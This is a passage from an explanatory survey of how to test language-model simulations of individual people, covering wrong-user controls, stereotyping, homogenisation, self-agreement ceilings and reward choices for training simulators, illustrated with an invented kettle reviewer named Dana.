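*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares people's own histories with replacement histories on six LaMP tasks. The researchers measured how much each history raised the log-probability of the correct output, as in the probability version of the recognition test, but averaged per token. With Qwen3.5-9B, the person's own records raised it by 0.041. Records from other people with similar subjects, length and relevance raised it by 0.024, and records from random people raised it by 0.012.

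About 59% of the benefit therefore remained when the records came from suitable strangers. Records can help as examples of how to do the task, whoever wrote them. The figure for the person's own history may also be somewhat too high, because Liu and colleagues had trained their system to prefer records that worked better than matched records from strangers.

### How much of the gap is topic

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, examined the wrong-user control in more detail. They used an early LaMP task in which a model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories, given a history of six earlier articles from the same person's profile. The test had 1,605 articles and 323 people. Always choosing the most common category would be right 47.6% of the time.

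Romanova and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B as the language model and kept its weights frozen. They trained a smaller added network to compress the six articles into eight lists of numbers that the language model could use. After training with each person's own history, they changed only the history and measured accuracy again.

The similar-user condition paired people so that the histories they exchanged were as alike as possible overall. Synthetic histories each combined six of other people's articles that together resembled the person's own six. In a stricter version, each replacement article also had the same category as the original. A separately trained version of the system never received a history. The table gives averages over three training runs.

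| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Own | 79.4% |
| Synthetic, matched on text and category | 78.4% |
| Synthetic, matched on text | 78.2% |
| None, system trained without histories | 77.1% |
| Own, category labels only | 76.7% |
| Similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, system trained with histories | 74.5% |
| Random user's, category labels only | 68.0% |
| Random user's | 69.2% |

The standard wrong-user control compares 79.4% with the person's own history to 69.2% with a random user's. This gap of 10.1 points (before rounding) overstates the evidence for personalization. The person's own history added only 2.3 points over no history, once the system had learned to work without one. The other 7.9 points arose because a random user's history made the answers worse, as someone else's football reports might when the task is an article about a budget debate.

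Removing the history only at test time also exaggerates its value. Doing so lowered performance by 4.8 points, about twice the history's real benefit, because a system trained with histories does badly without one.

Most of the gap came from topic. When the system received only the six category labels and no article text, the difference between own and random histories was still 8.7 points, or 86% of the full gap. A person's own history helped mainly when it already included the new article's category. Using it was then 9.7 points better than using no history, but 0.7 points worse in the other cases.

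Replacing a person's history with a synthetic one that had the same categories and similar text lowered the score by only 0.9 points. Each synthetic history combined articles from almost six people on average, so it did not represent any one person. Even this small drop is uncertain, since one method of calculating the 95% interval gave 0.1 to 1.8 points and another gave −0.3 to 2.1.

All 323 people also had articles in the full training set, so the system could have learned which answers tended to go with which history. Romanova and colleagues therefore trained new versions on half the people at a time and tested them on everyone. For people it had trained on, the system did 3.2 points better with their own history than with a similar user's. For new people, the advantage was 0.65 points (interval −1.1 to 2.2), which is inconclusive. The system still scored 7.9 points lower for new people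 when given a random user's history, so personalization would have looked strong in both groups under this ordinary control.

In another experiment, the researchers paired each person with a similar stranger's history and kept the pairing fixed throughout training. The model reached 78.9% accuracy, almost as good as training with people's own histories. Switching to their own histories at test time reduced accuracy to 76.1%. The model may have learned to recognize each borrowed history and used it as little more than a label for the person, or it may have learned from the topics in it. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

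The 86% figure from news categorization shouldn't be applied to reviews. There, the answer is itself a topic, so the topics in a person's history are bound to matter. Four reviews of one kettle share a topic, so a person's voice and judgement have more room to affect the choice between them. The news experiment also used a small model from 2024 and only six articles per person. However, a simpler version with the articles in the prompt and no training gave the same ordering, with accuracy of 66.2% using the person's own history, 63.9% using a similar user's, 60.7% using none and 58.3% using a random user's.

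LaMP's star-rating task is closer to reviews, but the history made hardly any difference there. The system's average error was 0.436 stars with the customer's own history, 0.446 with a random customer's and 0.447 with none. In a small test of film tagging, any history improved accuracy by about five points over a blank one, but for new users, their own history worked no better than a similar user's.

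### When a similar history does the most harm

An earlier experiment with graded replacements found almost the opposite pattern. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The model had to pick the reply that had persuaded the post's author. The test covered 133 posts by 41 authors.

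Zhang and colleagues' system, PRIME, gave each author a written profile and a small set of extra model weights trained on that author's history. When they replaced both with another author's, every measure fell. The score was lowest with the most similar author's profile and partly recovered with profiles of very different authors. In the news experiment, by contrast, a similar user's history reduced performance much less than a random user's.

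Zhang and colleagues suggest that two people can post about the same subjects and still find different arguments convincing. A model given a similar author's profile would therefore confidently apply the wrong preferences, while one given an unrelated profile would find little to apply and rely on general knowledge.

Knowing an author's usual topics often reveals the answer in news categorization, but it doesn't reveal which reply won in a ChangeMyView question, because all the replies answer the same post. This could explain the difference between the studies. If so, results for reviews of a single kettle might be more like those for the forum posts, and a similar customer's history could be actively misleading.

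But the experiments also differed in ways that could have made PRIME look more personal than it was. The swap changed the model's weights as well as the text it read. Every author tested had also contributed training data, and the news system too showed a clear advantage under that condition. The researchers had removed 194 of their original 327 questions because two small models could often answer them without a history, which left the questions where personal information was most likely to matter. With 133 questions, a first-choice accuracy of 23% has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, so the smaller differences between replacement profiles are uncertain.

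The forum test would settle this if it used one set of weights for everyone, swapped only the written history, and drew on authors who were absent from training. Comparing the results with those of a model trained without histories would show how much an author's own history helps. If similar authors' histories still did the most harm, the explanation based on individual preferences would be much stronger. If the drop disappeared, that would suggest the author-specific weights had caused it.

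### What a customer's history adds to a review

The experiments with news and forum posts do not show how much a history helps with a product review. *PeReGrINE* (Au and Lin, 2026) tested this on Amazon reviews in seven product categories. For each review, the model could use only material from before that review's date, including the customer's own reviews and other people's reviews of the product. Every customer had at least four earlier reviews, and every product had at least three.

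The model wrote a star rating, a title and a review from the product information, the customer's earlier reviews, other people's reviews of the product, or all three. The table shows the results for beauty products with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The last two columns measure distance from the customer's usual style, sentiment, length and ratings, and distance from the general opinion of the product. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

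| Evidence | ROUGE-L with real review | Exact star rating | Distance from customer | Distance from consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product information | 0.110 | 26.1% | 0.274 | 0.358 |
| Customer's history | 0.114 | 42.1% | 0.199 | 0.503 |
| Other people's reviews | 0.115 | 39.6% | 0.257 | 0.400 |
| All three | 0.123 | 37.1% | 0.251 | 0.399 |

The customer's history made the output more like that customer's past reviews, but less like what people generally thought of the product. Other people's reviews had almost the same effect on overlap with the real review as the customer's own history did. Part of the improvement from product information alone to all three sources could therefore come from other people's reviews rather than from personalization.

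The score for distance from the customer compares the generated review with the customer's average habits, not with their opinion of this particular product. A generated review of Dana's usual length and mood would score well even if it praised a kettle she disliked.

The history's advantage in predicting stars disappeared when Au and Lin used a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and added image captions. The model then predicted the exact rating correctly 53.8% of the time with the customer's history, 55.8% with other people's reviews and 58.8% with all the evidence. None of the four sets of evidence included another customer's history, so we can't tell from these results how much of the history's effect was specific to that customer.

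*PeReGrINE* also deals with a less obvious leak. A system often has more past reviews than fit in a prompt, so it searches for the most relevant ones. Some earlier setups used fragments of the target review as the search query. If the query is Dana's phrase "beeps like a lorry reversing", the search will favour other customers' complaints about the noise. With those complaints in the prompt, the model writes that the kettle is too loud, even though Dana's sentence never appears there. This search would be impossible in real use because the review would not exist yet.

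Au and Lin searched with the product information instead, and ranked other people's reviews partly by how closely their style matched the customer's. In a rerun on 100 beauty reviews, their method had a ROUGE-L of 0.160, compared with 0.148 for PGraphRAG, an earlier system that also searched a network of customers and products. PGraphRAG had a slightly smaller error in star ratings, 0.29 against 0.33. Au and Lin suggest that search queries closer to the answer carry more of its sentiment, which would especially help with ratings.

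### A sound test for Dana

In the rebuilt test, Dana's five earlier reviews form the history, and their text is the persona. The kettle review and its distractors were all written after both the last of those reviews and the model's training cutoff. The product description comes from the manufacturer, and nobody uses the kettle review to write, search for or select anything in the prompt.

The distractors are three-star reviews of the same kettle by customers whose histories most resemble Dana's. Here are three invented distractors and her real review.

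- "Takes four minutes for a litre. Temperature seems right. Lid pops up like toast, which I could live without."
- "Set it to 80, got 84. Fine for tea. Beeps like a lorry reversing and you cannot turn it off."
- "Good for green tea. Cord is 60 centimetres, so it sits by the sink. Louder than the old one. Keeping it."
- "Heats evenly and pours well. Dial markings wore off after two months. I now guess, and mostly guess right for coffee."

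All four have between 19 and 21 words, and choosing the one nearest to Dana's average length now gives the wrong answer. Several have a number, a small annoyance or a dry remark. The best remaining clue is that Dana compared the dial with a measurement, just as she had checked her scale against coins and found that her oven ran cold.

The tester builds a question like this for every person in the sample and tries the simple rules on each question. If choosing by length or shared words gives the right answer clearly more than 25% of the time, the distractors need revising. The model then answers every question under several conditions, with the candidates in the same shuffled order each time.

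| History in the prompt | What a score as high as with the person's own history would mean |
|---|---|
| None | The candidates or the model's training data give the answer away |
| A random customer's | The history makes no difference |
| A similar customer's | The model recognizes a type of customer |
| Five reviews by different people, matched to the person's own on product type and stars | Shopping and rating patterns are enough |
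| The person's own product names and stars, without the text | The wording of the reviews adds nothing |

Suppose 800 people take part, and the model is right 45% of the time when given each person's own history, 40% with a similar customer's history, 27% with a random customer's and 25% with none. A tester who ran only the random control would report an advantage of 18 points. The advantage over similar customers' histories is about five points, and this is the part that reflects the individual.

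Because the same people appear in both conditions, the uncertainty depends on how often the two answers disagree. Let *b* be the number of people the model gets right only with their own history, and *c* the number it gets right only with the similar customer's. For *n* people, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If *b* is 120 and *c* is 80, the difference is 40 people out of 800, or five points, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 8.4 points. With 200 people and the same proportions, the interval would run from −1.9 to 11.9 points. That range includes zero, so the result would not show that the person's own history helped.

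The same conditions work for the generation test. The model writes a kettle review from each history, and the tester compares each review with Dana's real one. If the simulator was trained on customer histories, the test must use people who weren't in the training data, and the version without a history should be a separate model trained without histories.

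## What failures reveal: stereotypes and the average person

When a model fails the rebuilt kettle test, its wrong answers can show what it relied on instead of Dana's history. It may have stereotyped her, choosing the answer it would predict for any woman of her age or any home baker. Or it may have defaulted to the agreeable reviewer it simulates when the prompt describes nobody in particular. If many simulated users share that default, they behave more alike than the real people do, which is called homogenisation.

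### Reading the wrong choices

Suppose Dana is 58, manages an office and has a grown-up daughter. A demographics-only persona would contain only these facts, and an empty persona would contain nothing about her. The tester asks the model the kettle question with each of these personas and with her full review history, then looks at which wrong answers it gives.

To make the wrong answers informative, the tester chooses each distractor for a reason. All four reviews below have three stars and 20 words.

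- Dana: "Set it to 80, got 84. Fine for tea. Beeps like a lorry reversing and you cannot turn it off."
- A 57-year-old mother who also works in an office: "My daughter gave me this. Nice colour, but the dial is fiddly and I need my glasses to read it."
- A 26-year-old joiner: "Third kettle for the workshop. Survived a drop. Slow to boil, and the cord is too short for my bench."
- The stranger whose review is closest to what the model writes with an empty persona: "Overall a solid kettle with handy temperature settings. The beep is a little loud, but it does the job well."

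The tester builds a set like this for every person in the sample. These invented figures show how often four models would choose each type of review.

| What the model relies on | The person's own | Same group | Different group | Default-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The individual | 55% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| The group | 36% | 36% | 14% | 14% |
| Its default character | 17% | 17% | 17% | 49% |
| Guesswork | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

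A model that uses only Dana's group can't tell her review from the other office worker's, because both people fit the description equally well. It still scores 36%, well above chance, without having learned anything specific to her. A gap between the results for her own review and the same-group one would be evidence that the model distinguishes Dana as an individual, but here the gap is zero.

A real model will probably show a mixture of these patterns. Choosing the same-group review may also be reasonable, since people of similar age and occupation may write alike. Comparing the model's choices with the full history to its choices with the demographics-only persona shows whether it uses the person's reviews. If it chooses same-group reviews 36% of the time with the demographics-only persona and 34% with the full history, the five reviews have barely affected its choices. A fall to 20% would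 mean that it had used them.

In the generation test, a stereotype can appear as exaggeration. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a way to measure this in *CoMPosT*. They had GPT-4 write about a topic as a particular kind of person, then compared the result with what it wrote on the same topic as an unspecified person. The simulation counted as a caricature if a classifier could tell the two apart and its wording was closer to the persona's typical words than to the topic's. Caricature was especially likely for political and marginalized groups and for general, uncontroversial topics.

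The simulated Dana who called the kettle "perfect for yeast" had the same problem on a small scale. Dana's reviews never mention yeast, so the word came from the model's stereotype of a home baker. But the caricature measure doesn't compare the simulation with a real person, so a simulated baker who isn't exaggerated could still be nothing like Dana.

### Five hundred answers against fourteen facts

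*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of full, demographics-only and empty personas. The researchers started with a panel of Americans who had each spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 panel members took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or the likelihood of applying for a job. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's digital twin, then answered the same questions.

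As before, accuracy is one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale, and correlation measures whether the twins differ from one another the way the people do.

| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full (over 500 answers) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only (14 answers) | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full persona, with an accuracy of 0.748, was only slightly more accurate than the other personas. On a seven-point scale, it was wrong by 1.51 points on average, compared with 1.52 for the demographics-only persona and 1.60 for the empty persona. The difference between the full and demographics-only personas was not statistically significant (p = 0.37).

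Correlation improved more clearly, from 0.080 with an empty persona to 0.197, but it is still low. The empty persona contained no information about the participants, but its correlation was above zero because some studies showed different people different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the wording.

Peng and colleagues also found that the full-persona twins' answers differed from the demographics-only twins' by 13.2% of the scale on average, from the empty persona's by 17.5%, and from those of the people they simulated by 25.2%. By this measure, a twin was more like a generic member of its demographic group than like the person who had answered 500 questions. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

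The direction of the errors gives some idea of the default character. Compared with the humans, the twins gave more trusting answers about other people, were more accepting of hiring algorithms and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They also scored higher than the humans on questions with correct answers, because GPT-4.1 has information about fees and surcharges that many shoppers lack. If a simulated Dana gives the right brewing temperature for every tea, those answers may reflect the model's training rather than what the real Dana knows.

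The twins were also more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. An average score can therefore hide a group of customers whom the model represents especially badly.

Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers. The best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero. A summary roughly a tenth as long as the full persona performed about as well.

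### Better order without smaller errors

The full persona improved correlation but not accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose four women with the same demographics review the kettle. The demographics-only persona gives the model no way to distinguish them, so it predicts three stars for each. With their full histories, its predictions reflect who is harder to please, but they are too high for all four women.

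| Customer | Real stars | Demographics only | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Jo | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dana | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Carol | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The average error is one star in both cases, and the scale has a range of four stars, so accuracy is 75% in both. But the predictions from the full history rank the four women in the right order, with a correlation of 1. The demographics-only predictions are the same for all four women, so Peng and colleagues would count their correlation as 0.

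One of their real outcomes, how much people felt they lacked control, shows nearly the same pattern. The full persona raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Which score matters depends on how the predictions will be used. A shop that wants to know which customers will be hardest to please could use the full-history predictions in the table. Those predictions would give the wrong answer to a manufacturer that wants to know whether the kettle will average more than three stars, because they average 3.5 and the real average is 2.5. The demographics-only persona's average of 3 is closer.

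### When the history holds too little

Peng and colleagues see the closeness between full and demographics-only twins as a sign of stereotyping. But the same closeness would appear if the 500 answers revealed little about how people respond to new questions.

Suppose Dana's five reviews contain almost no clue to how she will rate a kettle. The best guess from her reviews might then be 3.4 stars, and the best guess from her age and occupation 3.3. Her actual rating could easily be one or two stars away from both. The two guesses would then be much closer to each other than to her actual rating, even though the first guess made full use of her reviews.

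A lack of information also makes people look too alike. For each person, take the average answer we should expect given everything in the history, which is the best guess if we want to minimize squared error. If *r* is the correlation between these best guesses and the real answers, then

$$\frac{SD(\text{best guesses})}{SD(\text{real answers})}=r$$

where *SD* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary. If the history supports a correlation of only 0.3, even the best guesses will vary only 30% as much as the real answers. A guesser who knows little about each customer should keep close to the average.

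To find out how much information the personas held, Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a standard prediction method that isn't a language model. For each outcome, they trained XGBoost on some participants' personas and real answers to the new question, then tested it on the remaining participants. Even when it was trained on 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people.

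So GPT-4.1 may have extracted a fair amount of the available information. A better method or a larger sample might find more than XGBoost did, but XGBoost's low correlation makes it hard to blame the twins' weak results mainly on stereotyping.

When a model gives its best guess for each simulated customer, the answers bunch around the average, so the crowd contains too few enthusiasts and angry customers. The model can restore the variety by giving each customer a random plausible answer instead, but its typical error for individuals then grows by about 40% if the remaining uncertainty follows a bell curve. A tester should therefore decide beforehand whether the simulated users are supposed to predict individuals or reproduce the range of opinion.

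Exaggerated differences between group averages are a sign of stereotyping that ignorance does not explain. Suppose real home bakers rate the kettle 0.2 stars lower than other customers do. A careful guesser who knows only that someone bakes would also predict a gap of about 0.2 stars. If the simulated bakers rate it 0.8 stars lower, the model has exaggerated the difference. Smith found this kind of exaggeration in the Pew Research Center's simulated survey respondents.

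### A person's agreement with themselves

Park, Zou and colleagues found that other data support much better predictions (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024). Harry and Feng cite this study of 1,052 people. A November 2026 version reports new results with Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-4o.

An AI interviewed each participant by voice for about two hours. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American life and attitudes), completed a personality test and played economic games for real money. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The model answered the survey questions as each participant, without access to the answers it had to predict.

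| Source of the answers | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% |
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographics-only persona was barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding both the interview and the survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between that persona's accuracy and the participants' own consistency.

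The last row is the right standard because people don't always give the same answer twice. Someone who is unsure whether most people can be trusted may say "yes" on Monday and "no" two weeks later. A model that gets the second answer wrong hasn't necessarily misunderstood that person, and no amount of biography would reveal which answer they would give on a given day. The gap between 72.8% and 79.5% is therefore a fairer measure of what the model lacks than the gap between 72.8% and 100%.

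The retest has to happen before people's opinions really change. Otherwise, genuine changes of mind would count as inconsistency and make the standard too low. Park and colleagues compared their retest with longer-term data for 131 of the questions. On 108 of them, participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than the survey's established reliability, which suggests that the standard was not too lenient.

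Strictly speaking, self-agreement isn't a mathematical limit. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time. Two of their answers will match with probability

$$0.88^2+0.12^2=0.79$$

A model that always gave the person's usual answer would match 88% of the time, more often than the person's own answers match each other, but it would vary less than the person does. A simulated user that varied as the person does would match 79% of the time, so the person's rate of self-agreement is the proper ceiling for a faithful imitation.

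Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by this ceiling. The best simulation then scores 92%, but always giving the most common answer would score 75%, so adjusted scores should be compared with a baseline, just as raw scores should. Simulations based on interviews alone had adjusted scores of 83% with GPT-4o, the figure Harry and Feng cite, and 88% with Opus 5.5.

Park and colleagues also compared their simulations with a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, and with a stereotype, predicted from the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. The demographics-only simulation agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time. The simulation given interview and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. It also agreed with the person more often than with the stereotype,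 by 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 6.1). So a model with enough information about a person can match that person more closely than it matches the stereotype or its own default, though the margin over the stereotype was small.

The richer material also restored some of the missing variety. Answers from simulations given only demographics varied 70% as much as the participants' own, compared with 87% for simulations given interview and survey answers.

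Part of the improvement came from the model finding answers in the interviews. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7% when a model turned the interviews into bullet points, removing each person's way of speaking. The interviews therefore helped mainly by supplying facts, and the result is little evidence of whether the model could write in anyone's voice.

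The richer personas did not help with the economic games, where participants divided money or decided whether to cooperate. The average choice of all participants was at least as close to a person's real choice as the simulation's choice was. The simulations were also too rational, choosing closer to what would earn the most money than people did. A review partly expresses attitudes, as survey answers do, and partly reports what someone did, so Dana's habit of testing a dial might be harder to predict than her opinion that kitchen tools should be accurate.

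Shops rarely have two ratings of the same product from the same customer. To estimate the ceiling on how closely a simulated user can match a person's star ratings, a tester would need to ask some customers to rate a product again two weeks later. The similarity between a person's reviews of different products sets a ceiling for matching their style, but it doesn't show how reliably they would give the same product the same rating.

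### Two correlations that sound alike

Studies of simulated people often report high correlations that reveal little about individuals. Suppose Dana and a simulated Dana both rate ten products. Almost everyone gives the reliable thermometer five stars and the smelly baking mat two. The ratings from a model given only product information will therefore correlate highly with Dana's, and nearly as highly with any other customer's.

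The alternative is to take one product and calculate the correlation across people. This tests whether the simulated customers who dislike the kettle represent the people who really disliked it. Peng and colleagues used this stricter test for their figure of 0.197, and they suggest that it more often measures what social scientists want to know.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used several models to calculate correlations across people and across questions for the same person. In 17 decision-making tasks, correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. Correlations across questions were medium to large. The models tended to predict too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones, as would be expected if their predictions reflected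 the average person more than the individual.

In the same paper's personality study, full personas predicted individual answers better than demographics alone. A smaller persona with only the information most relevant to personality also predicted better than demographics, and nearly as well as the full persona. This suggests that five of Dana's reviews of kitchen tools may be more useful than fifty reviews of novels.

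### Seven hundred answers from a German household survey

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, June 2026) tested how well three open-weight models could predict the answers of 500 people to 183 held-out questions. The people were participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed households since 1984 about their work, housing, health, family and opinions. The panel's data were not collected for simulation.

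They varied how much the model knew. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B without a reasoning step and with the earlier questions and answers formatted as a conversation. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses on ordered or numerical answers but requires an exact match on categorical ones.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65–0.66 | 0 |
| 38 demographic answers | 0.706 | 0.265 |
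| Demographics and 182 other answers | 0.706 | 0.248 |
| Demographics and 364 other answers | 0.732 | 0.351 |
| Demographics and 546 other answers | 0.754 | 0.434 |
| Demographics and 728 other answers | 0.762 | 0.504 |

The full history beat the empty persona by almost 11 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues. Demographics accounted for nearly half of that gain, and the first 182 additional answers added nothing to it. Across all models and settings, Gemma 4 had the best accuracy (0.788) and Qwen 3 had the best correlation (0.590).

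More information helped most on questions where a model without a persona did badly. Giving the model the full history instead of only demographics raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of the questions and by 2.2 points on the easiest third. On an easy question, most people give the answer that the model would guess without a persona. On a test made up of such questions, a model that always simulates the average person would score nearly as well as one that accurately simulates the individual.

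Kinzinger and Hartmann also found less homogenisation. The simulated answers varied 99% as much as the real ones with Qwen 3, 88% as much with Gemma 4 and 107% as much with Ministral 3. However, simulated answers can vary as much as real ones without matching each person's answers. Ministral 3 had the most variation of the three models but the lowest correlation with the real answers.

Kinzinger and Hartmann think these models did so much better than the digital twins because the German data contain more individual information. The choice of questions probably also helped. They selected the held-out questions at random from the same survey, so the history would often contain closely related facts about a person's job or home. The digital twins had to answer questions from new studies. Similarly, Dana's opinion of a second digital scale would be easier to predict than her opinion of a kettle.

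A summary of a person's answers can also make that person seem more ordinary. One participant chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when other people distract her. The summary included only that she doesn't get annoyed, which could also describe someone much less certain. With the full history, all three models were more accurate when given the original questions and answers instead of a summary. Kusano found a similar advantage for reviews arranged as a conversation, although his ordinary prompt also contained the full text.

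### The average person on a video app

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* tests models on what people did on Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping app, rather than on what people say about themselves in surveys. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, dates from April 2026 and contains 2.12 million interactions from 200 users over three months, including likes, purchases, watch time and messages to customer service. The model receives a short demographic profile, the user's history and the current situation, and predicts what the user did next.

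Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score of any model, 44.55 out of 100. Three human annotators averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks. The annotators were strangers working from a searchable copy of the history, so a better model could beat their score, which isn't a ceiling the way a person's agreement with themselves is. Their higher score shows that the histories contained useful information that the models missed. Lack of information is therefore a weaker explanation for the models' failures here than it was for the digital twins.

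The widest gap was in messages to customer service, where an LLM judge scored Opus 4.5 at 57.21 and the annotators at 74.63. The gap was almost as wide for yes-or-no actions on videos, such as liking one (33.05 against 50.21), but much narrower for how long people watched. A score of 50 is better than it sounds because likes are rare, and predicting one for every video would score about 16.

The simulated users were too active. Real users took positive actions such as liking or buying less than 10% of the time, and the models overestimated engagement by 40% to 60%. In one case, a man over 50 watched a whole video about stone-ground flour and saw a similar flour for sale later that day. Nine of the eleven models predicted that he would add it to his basket, but he didn't. The models had matched the product to his interest in flour, but that interest was not enough to make him buy it.

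The simulated customers were also too polite. Real customers often wrote angrily to customer service about refunds, missing items and fakes, while the simulated ones tended to use phrases like "Could you" and "May I ask". One real customer demanded to know why an electric comb had not arrived after several weeks. Gemini 3 Flash began its version of the message with "Sorry", but most of the other models wrote a complaint, perhaps because the customer had threatened the shop earlier in the conversation.

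These habits suggest a shared default character, and the researchers tested for it directly. They described each user by the rates of 19 actions, such as how often that person liked or shared what they saw. Then they compared the typical distance between two samples of the same user's behaviour with the typical distance between different users:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{distance within a person}}{\text{distance between people}}$$

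Suppose Dana likes 2% of videos in one month and 4% in the next, and Marcus likes 10% and then 12%. Each person changes by 2 points, and the average distance between one of Dana's months and one of his is 8 points, so the ratio of the first to the second is 0.25. If the simulated Dana likes 40% and then 44%, and the simulated Marcus 45% and then 49%, each changes by 4 points, the average distance between them is 5 points, and the ratio is 0.8. It would then be hard to tell from a month's behaviour which of the two simulated users had produced it.

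The ratio was about 0.29 for the real users and between 0.7 and 0.87 for the simulated ones, so the simulated users had lost much of what distinguished them. In the invented example, though, the ratio rises partly because each simulated person varies more from month to month. A high ratio can come from unstable people as well as from similar ones, and small samples make everyone look unstable. A tester should report both distances and use the same number of actions for the real and simulated users.

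This is compatible with Harry and Feng's finding that models with a fixed persona are too consistent. They studied how one person's behaviour changes between situations, while the ratio compares average rates over many actions. A simulated Dana could react the same way to every video and still be almost identical to a simulated Marcus.

### What happens when the history belongs to someone else

OmniBehavior also has a version of the wrong-user control. The researchers gave the models the user's own history, another user's history or no history. AUC here measures how well the model separates actions the user took from actions the user did not take, and 0.5 is again chance. F1 scores the predictions of yes-or-no actions from 0 to 1. The results for Qwen3-235B were as follows.

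| History | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| None | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Another user's | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The version without a history still contained the user's demographic profile, so the middle row is in effect a demographics-only persona. Age, sex and education gave the model almost no help in predicting which videos a person would like, while adding the user's own history raised the AUC by 0.15. This is good evidence that models make some use of individual histories.

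The gap between real and swapped histories is limited evidence that the models understand the individual. The study does not report matching the swapped histories by topic, so much of the gap could come from knowing that one user watches cookery videos and another watches football.

A model can use a person's history without acquiring that person's judgement. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built twins of 710 people who had taken part in recorded video calls with strangers. Each twin, running on Qwen3.8-27B, read one of its owner's real conversations and rated how much the owner liked the other person, from 1 to 7. The real participants' ratings averaged 6.0, while the twins' averaged 4.3 to 4.5. The model's default character therefore isn't always too positive, and a tester needs to measure the direction of its bias for each task.

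When Ye and colleagues gave each twin its owner's average rating from other calls, the twins' average rose to 5.71, much closer to the owners' real average. The twins' ratings correlated with the owners' at 0.284. When they gave each twin another person's average instead, the correlation dropped to 0.005.

Giving the twins their owner's average improved the correlation by only 0.04 over giving no average (95% interval −0.05 to 0.14), so the large drop with the wrong average is weaker evidence of personalization than it appears. The drop occurred mainly because the wrong average misled the twins, which relied heavily on whatever number they received and didn't weigh it properly against the conversation. Combining the twin's original rating with the owner's average in a statistical formula worked at least as well as giving the twin the average, with a correlation of 0.301.

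The same could happen with Dana. Her five past ratings average 3.8 stars, and a model given them could predict four stars for the kettle without using any information about it. Swapping in the ratings of a customer who always gives five stars would change the prediction, so the model would appear to have learned something personal. The tester can check by removing the star ratings from both histories and leaving only the text. If the predictions no longer differ, the model was copying Dana's average, and her remarks about coins, batteries and burnt rubber had made no difference.

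## Training simulators to pass the test

Most of the simulated users described so far came from a prompt alone. A developer can also train the model on the matching test's data, which includes many people's review histories and the reviews they later wrote. But training raises whatever score the developer chooses, and that score can rise without the simulated user becoming more like the real person.

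The two main training methods are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads Dana's history and the name of the kettle, and training adjusts its weights to make her real review more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several reviews, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring reviews more likely.

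With reinforcement learning, the developer has to decide what to reward. Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded agreement with the written persona and with earlier lines, which cut inconsistency by more than 55%. But their reward didn't depend on what any real person had said. Researchers who start from real people's words disagree about whether to reward matching the exact words, expressing the same points and attitudes, or writing a reply that a judge can't tell from the person's own.

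### Rewarding the exact words

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, argue for training simulators to predict a person's exact words. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 11,000 written conversations about daily life to predict what a speaker would say next. They trained some versions to raise the log-probability of the real reply, and others using scores from an LLM judge. The judge scored how close a generated reply was in meaning to the real one and how much of the real reply's information it included.

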